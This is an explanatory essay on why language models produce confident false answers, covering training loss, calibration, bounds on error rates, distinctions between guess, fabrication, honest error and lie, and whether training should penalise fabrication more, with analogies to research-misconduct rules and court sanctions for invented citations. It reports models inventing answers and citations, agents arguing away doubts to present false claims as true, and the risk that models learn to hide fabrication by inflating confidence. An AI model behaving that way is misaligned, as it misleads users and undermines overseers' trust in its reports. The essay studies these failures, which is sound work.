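# Penalising confident fabrication more than honest error in AI answers, and telling the two apart

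## Why language models answer questions they cannot answer

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chatbot built on one answers a question by continuing the conversation. Some of its answers are false, and the false ones, usually called "hallucinations" by researchers, are often as fluent and specific as the true ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives an example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

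Other wrong answers have much stronger grounds. For instance, a model may repeat a date that several reputable sources got wrong. Should training and testing penalise a wrong answer with almost no grounds more than one with good grounds, and could anyone tell the two apart? Both questions depend on why a model answers when it lacks the information, which stems from how developers train it.

### Predicting the next word

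Training has two main stages. The first, pretraining, uses an enormous collection of text. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It should put nearly all the probability on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but spread it over thousands of places and years after "She was born in".

The training program then checks which token actually came next in the text and computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for one given 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the same token would get a higher probability, and it repeats this process trillions of times. Multiplying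 the token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole sentence, so pretraining produces a probability distribution over complete continuations. To write text, the program draws one token at a time according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the text.

Nobody marks this text as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, points out that the model gets only examples of what people wrote.

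The second stage, post-training, turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate example conversations. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers, a grader (a person, a program or another model) gives each one a numerical reward, and training shifts the model towards answers that get higher rewards. This is the only step that scores complete answers, and it also lets developers decide what reward to give abstention, which means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know".

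### The exam comparison

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a March 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objected to the word "hallucination" because it makes AI systems look mad, or at least incomprehensible, and he thinks the behaviour is neither. As a schoolboy he filled in bubble C whenever he didn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question, and probably gained a few points that way. He never did the equivalent on short-answer questions, though the same arithmetic applies, since a wrong answer scored no worse than a blank. He could have written "John Smith" when asked, for example, who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona from Mexico. About one American in 10,000 has that name, so giving it for every such question might have earned him about one extra point in his whole school career.

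He extends the idea to an essay question on the cotton gin, with a spoof answer that says Thomas Edison invented it in 1910 and cites a historian called John Smith. Pupils rarely try this because they would look like idiots. AI systems have no shame to stop them, which explains the title.

The comparison correctly shows that an answer with a tiny chance of being correct can still be the best one available, and that giving it can be sensible under a particular way of marking. (Alexander also says that features related to deception are active inside models when they do this, which is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.) But he oversimplifies training when he writes that "guessing correctly is rewarded, guessing incorrectly isn't punished". As a commenter at Astral Codex Ten explained, this is wrong for pretraining, where the model gives a probability to every token rather than picking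 one, and is penalised more the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

One of Alexander's examples is the sentence "I went out with my friend Mr. ___". A model that put nearly all its probability on "Smith" would incur an enormous loss whenever the next word was "Jones". Pretraining therefore penalises misplaced confidence heavily, and a model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each surname occurs in that position.

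When a language model gives a single answer, the user can't see how uncertain the model was. Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text. The model minimises its average loss, at ln 365 or about 5.9, by giving each date a probability of roughly 1/365. That distribution accurately represents the model's ignorance, but the user sees only one date drawn from it. An answer such as "15 June" will be wrong 364 times in 365, yet it looks exactly like a date that appeared a thousand times in the training text. Asking again will probably produce a different date, as it did with Kalai's birthday.

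A language model gives "I don't know" about as much probability as the training text does. An obituary gives the date of birth or leaves it out, and rarely says that the writer doesn't know it. When writers do say they don't know something, they are describing their own ignorance, which is a poor guide to what the model has learned. Adding more "I don't know" to the training text would therefore not solve the problem. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the OpenAI paper, allows for training data with many abstentions and no errors, and falsehoods still arise.

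Alexander's exam analogy fits reinforcement learning much better than it fits pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model submits one answer and gets one mark. If the grader gives zero for both a wrong answer and a blank, guessing "John Smith" earns a higher mark on average than leaving the answer blank.

### Calibration

Calibration means a good match between confidence and results. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was "30% chance of rain". Likewise, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a model that gets few answers right can still be calibrated if its confidence is correspondingly low.

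Pretrained models are surprisingly good at matching their confidence to their accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran, Bradley and other researchers at Apple (2025), reports more than 650 experiments on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. The models had from about half a billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers put each question to a model 50 times with random sampling, grouped the replies by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Models with only pretraining were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones.

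The proposed explanation is based on the training loss. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on some group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, shifting a little probability away from it would lower the loss. Training on the next word tends to make such easy improvements. The argument assumes that the model can predict, before it writes anything, how its answers will be distributed. This is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but much less so for a long calculation. Consistent with this, calibration got worse on mathematics when the models reasoned step by step.

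Calibration also got worse after some kinds of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model from the French company Mistral. The pretrained version and the version further trained on example conversations were fairly well calibrated. The third version, which developers had then optimised towards preferred answers, was clearly not. Many of the post-trained models in the study were overconfident. OpenAI had seen a similar change in GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

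A pretrained model often contains usable information about how likely it is to be right. That information is in how the model distributes probability across possible answers, which a single sampled answer doesn't show.

### Facts that no pattern can supply

Language models almost never misspell common words or forget to close a bracket, but they get birthdays wrong because birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. In OpenAI's analogy, a program given enough labelled photographs of pets can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photographs will teach it to work out a new pet's birthday. Spelling follows regularities that recur across millions of documents, and arithmetic follows rules, so a model can get 2.345754 < 8.754 right even if that comparison never appeared in its training data. No pattern or rule gives the year Stephen King's *The Shining* came out, so for a model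 to learn that it was 1977, the fact has to appear in its training data, usually more than once.

In 2024, Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave a first estimate of how many such errors to expect, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that are asked questions and can abstain. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

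The facts that appear only once in the training text are used to estimate how much the model never saw. This does not mean that the model fails on those facts themselves. The idea comes from Alan Turing. If someone had read every document in the collection except one, the fact in that document would be new to them exactly when it appeared nowhere else, and so only once in the whole collection. So if a fifth of the documents carry one-off facts, about a fifth of new documents from the same source should carry facts the model has never seen. For those facts, any date the model names has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If it names dates about as often as the training text does, it will get nearly all of that fifth wrong.

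For birthdays, with s for the share of one-off facts and N for the number of training examples, the bound reads, with 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small. The third term corrects for finite data and isn't always negligible. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples but about 8% for one million. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, which is consistent with the formula because its δ would be large.

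The bound rests on strong assumptions. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from equally likely options and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and there is only one way to write it. The training data contain no mistakes and consist of the same kind of questions and answers that the model will later face. Kalai and colleagues concede that this last part is unrealistic, and expect real error rates to be higher. The bound also doesn't account for errors with other causes. Scholarly references, for instance, tend to appear in many places, so few should occur only once in the training data, yet models became notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do.

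Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship. They trained simple word-pair models on facts about films, varied the share of facts that appeared once from 0 to 100%, and saw the rate of false statements rise from about zero to about 50%. The share alone would suggest a rate twice as high, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. They then trained small neural language models on synthetic biographies. In one of these models, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by roughly 40% but worsened calibration, the trade-off the theory predicts. Two GPT-2 models improved by only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came early. All these models are small by current standards, so the experiments support the direction of the effect more than its size.

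Giving up calibration would only partly solve the problem of false statements, according to Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*. Working with the 2024 version of the theory, they prove that a model that produces any statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce some false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not remove the problem. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

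That assumption fails in science. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, note that in a structured field such as materials science, some statements absent from the training data are much more plausible than others. If a model proposes candidates that each have an even chance of being true, it should make one discovery for every falsehood. In their experiments with chemical formulas and DNA sequences, training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct discoveries. Answers that go beyond the training data can therefore be useful, and a scheme that suppressed them all would lose the useful ones too.

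### What later training changes

These results all concern pretrained models, and they don't show that false answers are inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never make anything up. It would use a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and would answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would be badly calibrated as a model of text, but that wouldn't matter to its users.

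Real products have moved some way in that direction. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |

The two models got almost the same number of questions right. The newer one declined to answer about half the questions, and 46% of the answers it gave were right, against 24% for the older model. In a Stanford study, the newest models also hardly ever cited works that don't exist, according to *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Vladimir Gubailovsky's November 2026 report for the Russian magazine TechInsider.

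Even the best models have gaps in their knowledge. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall across many fields, the most accurate model in late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% of the questions right. Whether it abstains or answers wrongly on the rest depends heavily on post-training and on how developers score the results. The usual headline figure is accuracy alone, and by that measure o4-mini scores two points higher than its more careful successor.

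## Guess, fabrication, honest error and lie

OpenAI's o4-mini got 75% of the SimpleQA questions wrong, and its accuracy score treats all of those answers alike. Some may have repeated a mistake that runs through the training text, while others may have been dates picked almost at random. Three questions help to tell such answers apart:

1. Did the model have the right answer, or evidence for it? It may have learned the answer in training, or received it in a document or search result along with the question.
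2. How probable was its answer by its own lights? The model may have put 90% on the answer it gave, or 1%.
3. What did it convey about that probability? "It was 1977" conveys near-certainty, and "possibly the late 1970s, but I'm not sure" doesn't.

A guess is an answer to which the model assigns a low probability, whether or not it is right. A fabrication is a guess presented as established fact, with invented detail. An honest error is a wrong answer that the model had good reason to expect to be right. A model lies only if it states as true a claim to which it assigns a low probability, while having the right answer or evidence against the claim.

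What counts as a "low" chance of being right depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Giving an answer with a 30% chance of being right may be fine in a pub quiz but reckless when the question is about drug doses.

A model can assign an answer high probability without having good grounds for it. If an overconfident model assigns 90% probability to each answer in a group and half of them are wrong, the wrong ones aren't guesses by the model's own estimate, but they aren't well-founded errors either. So the definitions work best for calibrated models.

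### Two meanings of "confident"

Researchers use "confident" to mean either an assured tone or a high internal probability. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) calls a response confident if it doesn't explicitly express uncertainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) measures certainty from the model's probabilities. An invented birthday such as "15 June" is confident in tone but highly uncertain by the model's probabilities, and this mismatch makes it a fabrication.

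*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises standard tests for checking only accuracy, so that a model that is wrong with high confidence gets the same mark as one that is wrong but expresses doubt. Recording the doubt would improve the tests, but separating fabrication from honest error also requires the model's internal probability, because the two are usually stated in the same flat tone.

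### Seven test cases

| Case | Right answer available? | Own probability | Conveys | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name: "John Smith negotiated the purchase" | No | Very low | Certainty | Fabrication |
| Widespread misconception: the Great Wall is visible from the Moon | Perhaps, but outweighed | High | Certainty | Honest error |
| Arithmetic slip: 17 × 24 = 418 | Yes, by calculation | High | Certainty | Honest error |
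| Invented citation | No | Very low | Certainty | Fabrication |
| Labelled guess: "I don't know, but perhaps 15 June" | No | Very low | Doubt | Guess |
| Lucky guess: "It's 15 June", which happens to be right | No | Very low | Certainty | Fabrication, though true |
| Wrong answer to a question the model gets right under another prompt | Yes | High or low | Certainty | Depends on the probability |

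The misconception counts as an honest error because a model whose training text mostly repeats a myth has the same grounds for it as for thousands of truths it learned the same way. The arithmetic slip (the correct product is 408) counts as an honest error only because the model's method usually works on problems of that size. If the model had to multiply two twelve-digit numbers without writing anything down, most of the middle digits of its answer would be guesses.

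The probability has to be that of the whole claim, because each added detail makes an answer less likely to be true, even though it makes the answer look better researched. Suppose a model writing a citation assigns 30% to an author's surname, 20% to the year given that surname, and 5% to the title given both. No single part is below 5%, but the complete reference has a probability of 0.3%.

The lucky birthday is a fabrication, odd as it sounds to say that of a true statement, because the model had no better grounds for it than for any of the wrong birthdays. A grader that only compares answers with a key will give it full marks.

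The last case is the hardest, and researchers have studied it most.

### Missing knowledge and failed recall

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) labels a wrong answer HK− if the model lacked the knowledge needed to answer correctly, and HK+ if it had that knowledge.

To test for knowledge, the researchers put each question to the model six times, after three sample questions with correct answers. For one reply the model took the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), and for the other five it sampled with moderate randomness. If none of the six replies contained the reference answer, the question went into the HK− group. If all six did, they classed the answer as known. They left out questions for which only some of the replies contained it.

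They then asked the known questions again in four altered settings:

- an instruction to be entirely factual and precise
- a request for help in the voice of an invented persona
- a story, with spelling mistakes, about two students who need only half marks to pass a test
- three other questions with wrong answers, placed before the real one.

An error in any of these settings counted as HK+. The tests covered three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The models got between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrong in these settings. The wrong examples caused the most errors (11–24%), but even the instruction to be factual led to errors on 4–12%. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, had given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but gave the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful.

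Simhi and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by adding one more sentence to the prompt, asking for factual answers regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the HK+ errors, depending on the model and setting, but at most about 3% of the HK− errors. Because better prompting can't supply a fact the model never learned, this is decent evidence that the six-reply test distinguishes what a model knows from what it doesn't.

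The 4–24% is a share of the questions that a model knew, so HK+ errors make up a smaller part of all errors than one might assume from that range. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same models, reports that Llama got 66% of TriviaQA questions right in all six replies and 31% wrong in all six. With the factual instruction, it erred on 5.3% of the questions it knew, or 3.5% of the total. Llama therefore knew the answer in only about one in ten of its errors. On Natural Questions, which was harder for the models, the share was about one in twenty.

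The balance seems to be reversed in larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it in more than half of eight attempts when given the passage that precedes it in the article. It counted as known if the model met the same threshold on each of four questions asked without the passage. Two of these questions ran in the reverse direction, for example from a venue to the band that first played there instead of from the band to the venue. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. That figure fell to 11–12% when the models could reason before answering.

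That is a strict test of recall, because failing any one of the four questions counts as failing the test. Using Wikipedia also favours the models, since its facts tend to appear in many other places. The birthdays of private people are presumably much more like the one-off facts in the theory of Kalai and colleagues, where the model never had the answer. Still, when a leading model gets a well-documented fact wrong, it's no longer safe to assume that it lacks the knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found something similar when models had to choose between two scientists. With one Claude configuration, 61% of the errors came on questions where the model had answered both underlying factual questions correctly.

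All these figures depend on how researchers test for knowledge. Kim and colleagues use a much looser test than six correct replies out of six. They rephrase a question up to 30 ways and vary the instructions and the sampling. If any attempt gives the correct answer, they call the original mistake a "semantic illusion", meaning that the knowledge was accessible. If no attempt is correct and the model never expresses doubt, they call the mistake a "confabulation". For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 62% of wrong answers were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations.

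I would read "accessible" cautiously here, and the paper's own numbers show why.

A typical question in the semantic illusion group got a correct answer on only 13–17% of its rephrasings. A model with a 15% chance of answering correctly on each try has an 80% chance of being right at least once in ten independent tries. Some of these "accessible" answers may therefore be lucky guesses, which Simhi and colleagues' test would have excluded.

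When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that allowed the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of wrong answers, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. One doubtful reply under any of the conditions was enough to move a question from confabulation to expressed uncertainty, so the models weren't hedging every time. But for most of the errors that no rephrasing could correct, the models sometimes expressed doubt when the instructions allowed it.

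The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model may have a fact that it never produces. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites earlier work in which models ranked the correct answer first among candidates but failed to generate it even with extensive sampling. The paper's own test gives the model the first token of the right answer and checks whether the model can complete it. To control for the help any hint gives, the test also uses the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that the model found equally plausible before the hint.

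### Wrong, knowledgeable and certain

Whether a model had the right answer doesn't settle how probable it found the wrong one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues looked for HK+ errors that the model made with high certainty, and named them CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". They tested Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters, including versions tuned to follow instructions, and measured certainty in three ways:

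- the probability of the first token of the answer
- the gap between that probability and the runner-up's
- semantic entropy, for which one samples several answers and groups them by meaning; it is low when most of them agree.

They then set the cut-off between certain and uncertain at the value that gave the fewest certain wrong answers and uncertain right answers combined, in samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the HK+ errors were still above this cut-off.

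One of the two prompts in that study was the story with spelling mistakes, so odd prompts may have caused the errors. For *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues wrote 56 more natural prompts, which human annotators rated as neutral. Across *HACK*'s settings, the models got 3–14% of known questions wrong. With the natural prompts, 9–43% of such errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. Multiplying the two upper figures gives about 6% of the questions a model knew. Such high-certainty errors are therefore uncommon among answers as a whole, but they are a substantial part of the errors made despite knowledge.

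High-certainty errors also recur on the same questions more often than chance would explain. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, these errors overlapped by 26–41% between two different prompts, compared with 5–14% for random sets of errors of the same size.

"High certainty" can mean less than it sounds, though. For Mistral under one prompt the cut-off was a probability of 0.5, which is hardly firm conviction. The stronger evidence comes from the instruction-tuned version of the same model, where about 20% of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. (In the version without that tuning, about 20% had 0.5 or more, which fits the loss of calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues saw after post-training.)

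The findings are also limited because the researchers provoked the errors on purpose, the questions all had short answers, and the models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Matching answers word for word is another limit, because it can count a correct answer as an error when the wording differs. To avoid this, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* discarded 10–45% of the apparent errors.

*HACK* combines knowledge and certainty into four categories:

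| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The names in the bottom row are confusing. A firmly held misconception falls under "uninformed guess", although the model does not treat it as a guess. An invented birthday counts as "informed hedging", even though "It's 15 June" contains no hedge. *HACK* can't identify fabrications because it has no axis for what the answer conveys.

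### Hallucination, confabulation, bullshit, lie

"Hallucination" is the most common term and the least precise. Researchers first used it for text that was unfaithful to a source, such as a summary with an added fact, and later for almost any false output. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work.

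"Confabulation" comes from clinical work on patients who fill gaps in memory with false stories without intending to deceive anyone. The term suits an invented birthday quite well, and it doesn't imply that the model perceives things that aren't there. But the patients typically hold their stories with high confidence, whereas a fabricating model gives its answer a low probability. The drawback of Kim and colleagues' narrower definition is that a firmly held misconception would also count as a confabulation, because it too survives every rephrasing.

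The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to the truth, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply the term to chatbots. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that bullshit requires no intention, because any process that rewards text for sounding convincing, regardless of its accuracy, produces it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures a model's indifference to truth with an index that can be compared before and after training on human feedback.

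Frankfurt's concept of bullshit covers the lucky guess, which "hallucination" does not, because bullshit need not be false. However, the concept is too broad to be useful here if it describes everything a chatbot writes, since it would put "Paris is the capital of France" in the same class as an invented citation. Whether the description fits also depends on how developers train the model. A grader that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank rewards truth but scores error and silence the same, which is a narrower fault than indifference to truth and easier to fix.

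Scott Alexander originally planned to call his Astral Codex Ten essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations". Friends talked him out of it, arguing that a model that answers "John Smith" has no better answer to conceal. They seem right. The model may still mislead the reader about how good its answer is, but that makes the answer a fabrication rather than a lie.

*HACK* goes further than Alexander and describes HK+ errors as "dishonest", because the answers contradict what the model knows. The word is too strong. In the Greenland example the answer was produced by greedy decoding, so "Arctic fox" began with the model's most probable token. Nothing shows that the model favoured the polar bear under that prompt and wrote something else.

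*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a stricter test for deception, which excludes ordinary mistakes. The model's reasoning must show that it recognises the falsehood and goes on to present it as credible to a particular recipient. Some cases are still hard to classify. *Trilemma* (2026) put AI agents in situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task conflicted. The agents acknowledged 20 of their false claims in their written reasoning. In 18 of the 20 they then argued the doubt away, and in 12 they ended up treating the claim as true. By that point the model may have assigned the claim a high probability, as in an honest error. But an honest error also needs good grounds, and a model doesn't gain them by arguing itself out of contrary evidence.

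### Do these distinctions require beliefs?

One objection is that a language model has no beliefs, and so can be neither honest nor mistaken. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes a careful version of this argument. People say false things in good faith, to deceive, or because they tend to make things up. The paper argues that only the last of these literally applies to a chatbot, because the first two require beliefs or intentions that a chatbot lacks. It describes a chatbot as playing a character, with no views of its own behind the role.

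In the game of Twenty Questions, a human player picks an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot usually picks nothing and gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the chatbot may name a different object that fits those answers just as well.

But the same test can separate an outdated answer from an invented one. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model that says France are the world champions because its training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. They compare this to a person speaking in good faith, although they think it arises differently. Such a model will tend to say "France" every time it is asked, while an invented birthday changes from one attempt to the next. That difference can be measured whether or not either answer expresses a belief.

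The three questions can be put in the same terms by asking whether the model produces the right answer under other conditions, how much probability it gives to the answer it chose, and what a reader would understand from the wording. Calderon and colleagues define both "encodes" and "knows" purely by behaviour, and Kim and colleagues define accessible knowledge the same way, so neither group has to decide whether a model has a mind.

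The labels depend on the tests. Kim and colleagues point out that trying more rephrasings can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse. "The model knew" therefore means only that the model answered correctly under the conditions tested, and two laboratories can label the same error differently without either having made a mistake.

Lying is harder to define by behaviour alone, because a false answer that contradicts the model's other answers may just be a failure of recall. Reading the model's written reasoning helps, but *Trilemma* had no access to the closed models' reasoning, so it had to label their misdirection without checking whether they had acknowledged it there.

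## Whether fabrication deserves the heavier penalty

The case for penalising a fabrication more heavily than an honest error has three premises:

1. Penalties exist to change later behaviour.
2. A model that guesses could have abstained or labelled its answer as a guess, whereas a model in honest error had no signal to act on.
3. If a model states guesses as fact, its assured tone becomes worthless to the reader, even on the questions it knows well.

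Choosing a penalty doesn't require deciding whether a model is to blame. In reinforcement learning, a penalty is a number that makes similar answers less likely, so developers only have to decide which answers they want fewer of. On a public test, the penalty influences developers instead, because it changes which models score well.

The second premise concerns how many right answers are lost when a model is pushed to abstain. Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence in each answer. About ten answers will be wrong, but because its confidence is the same for all 100, it could avoid those errors only by declining every question, which would lose about 90 right answers. Now suppose it answers 100 questions about birthdays that were not in its training data. Declining all of those would, on average, avoid more than 99 errors and lose about a quarter of one right answer.

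A reader who knows that a model's confident answers are right 95% of the time can allow for the other 5%, which includes honest errors. But if the model also states invented birthdays and citations just as confidently, the reader can no longer apply that figure to any particular answer, and has to check everything or accept some inventions.

### Objections

A wrong dose harms a patient just as much whether the model invented it or took it from a textbook with a misprint, which is a good reason to penalise every wrong answer. Fabrication can still warrant a heavier penalty, because a penalty can only prevent later harm, and preventing fabrications means losing far fewer right answers than preventing honest errors.

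Honest errors can also be careless. A model that is 90% sure of a dose may answer without checking, even though it has a search tool that would settle the matter in a second. It has no sign that this particular answer is wrong, but one in ten such answers is. Penalising an overconfident model's errors can also teach it to be less sure. So the second premise can't justify removing the penalty for confident errors entirely. The remaining penalty will encourage checking most where the model is least sure, because a check is most likely to change the answer there.

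Some guesses are welcome. Someone who asks for ten possible reasons why an experiment failed wants all ten, even though most will be wrong. A doctor may want the most likely diagnosis even if its probability is only 30%. A penalty on fabrication need not discourage such guesses, because the request or the wording makes clear that they are guesses. But the grader then has to consider the request and the wording as well as the answer. If the correct date is not 15 June, a grader that only compares dates with an answer key will penalise "perhaps 15 June, but I'm not sure" as heavily as a confident "15 June".

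Penalising fabrication more heavily than error also rewards hiding the fabrication. Shame has the same problem. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander recalls a boy who made things up in a twelfth-grade presentation, which was so embarrassing that Alexander has never forgotten it. People feel much less shame over a reasonable mistake, so shame already penalises fabrication more heavily. But an audience can react only to how an answer looks, so it laughs at an absurd invention and lets a plausible one pass, which teaches people to invent plausibly.

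Training could do the same to a model. If the penalty depends on measured confidence, a model can reduce the penalty by guessing less or by becoming more confident in its guesses, for instance by generating arguments for an answer before giving it. The agents in *Trilemma* showed that models can do this, but not that a penalty would teach them to. This objection doesn't refute the three premises, but it limits what evidence a penalty can safely rely on.

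### Research misconduct

People's confidence is hidden too, and some institutions have long had to decide what counts as evidence of it. The United States has detailed rules on misconduct in research that its Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, funds. The latest version applies to allegations that institutions receive on or after 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*.

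The rules define research misconduct as fabrication (roughly, making up data), falsification or plagiarism, and they exclude honest error and differences of opinion. Under the current text, in the eCFR's *Title 42*, a finding of misconduct has three requirements:

- The conduct departed significantly from accepted practice in the field.
- The researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
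- The evidence makes the allegation more likely than not.

Recklessness is the closest match to a model's guess, because it doesn't require intent to deceive. The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees these cases, explains it in *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026). The researcher must have known of a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and been indifferent to it. Showing that the researcher should have taken more care is not enough.

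A model that states an answer as fact while giving it a 1% chance of being right meets something like this standard, if that estimate counts as knowing the risk, but a model that was 90% sure and skipped a check probably doesn't.

Investigators can't observe indifference, so they look for evidence of it in emails from the time, successive versions of manuscripts and images, and interviews with witnesses. A motive counts as evidence of intent, and so does a set of falsifications that all support the researcher's hypothesis.

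When a researcher claims honest error, the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) recommends asking whether the incident is isolated, whether the mistake is scientifically plausible, whether other researchers could easily have made it, and whether the researcher took reasonable steps to correct it.

Some of these tests carry over to language models. If several unrelated models make the same mistake, it may well come from their training text. But consistent errors can mean something different in a model than in a researcher. Errors that all favour one hypothesis make a researcher look guilty, whereas a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is more likely to have learned a misconception than to be guessing.

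The rules are also meant to discourage hiding evidence. The institution has to prove its case, but it counts as evidence of misconduct if a researcher knowingly destroys the relevant records after hearing of the allegation, or claims to have the records but refuses to hand them over. This is harder to copy in training, because thousands of small adjustments could make a signal of doubt less reliable without anyone, or any model, deciding to conceal it.

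### Invented citations in court

Courts face a closer version of the problem, because many lawyers now file briefs with citations that a language model invented. The lawyer usually says the mistake was accidental, and judges pay close attention to how the lawyer responds once someone notices it.

In December 2025 a government lawyer in North Carolina filed a brief with invented quotations from real cases. He first told the court he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake, and admitted using AI only when the judge questioned him about the quotations at a hearing. He said he had overwritten his draft, panicked, used AI to catch up, and failed to check the result.

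In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina rejected a lawyer's excuse that he had meant to check a brief he prepared with an AI tool. The court reasoned that he had chosen to use the tool and file the brief, and that lawyers can now foresee that such tools invent authorities. It also disbelieved his claim that he had panicked, since he filed a week before the deadline. It concluded that he had acted "knowingly and intentionally", but limited the sanction to a public reprimand because he had already lost his job.

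That conclusion seems to stretch the word "knowingly". Using a tool known to invent quotations, and not checking its output, looks much more like recklessness as the research rules define it, and those rules don't allow a finding of both. The judge relied heavily on the lawyer's lack of candour, which is good evidence that the lawyer wanted to avoid blame but weaker evidence of what he knew when he filed.

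Other courts have checked whether a lawyer's excuse was true. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), a lawyer filed a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misrepresentations, then blamed inaccurate summaries on public legal websites. The court looked up the summaries and found none of the quotations in them. It ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500, and Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod wrote that the sanction would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. When a language model's answer cites a document as its source, a grader can likewise check whether the document contains the mistake.

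An earlier ruling in the same case shows how courts treat claims that merely turn out to be false. A lower court had ordered the lawyer's colleague and his firm to pay about $20,000 under Rule 11, which governs the claims lawyers make in federal court, partly because the lawsuit rested on false allegations. The appeals court cancelled the order because the colleague hadn't had enough opportunity to defend the investigation he had done before suing. Rule 11 requires a lawyer to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when filing it, according to the legal database Casemine, and this test is very close to the one for an honest error.

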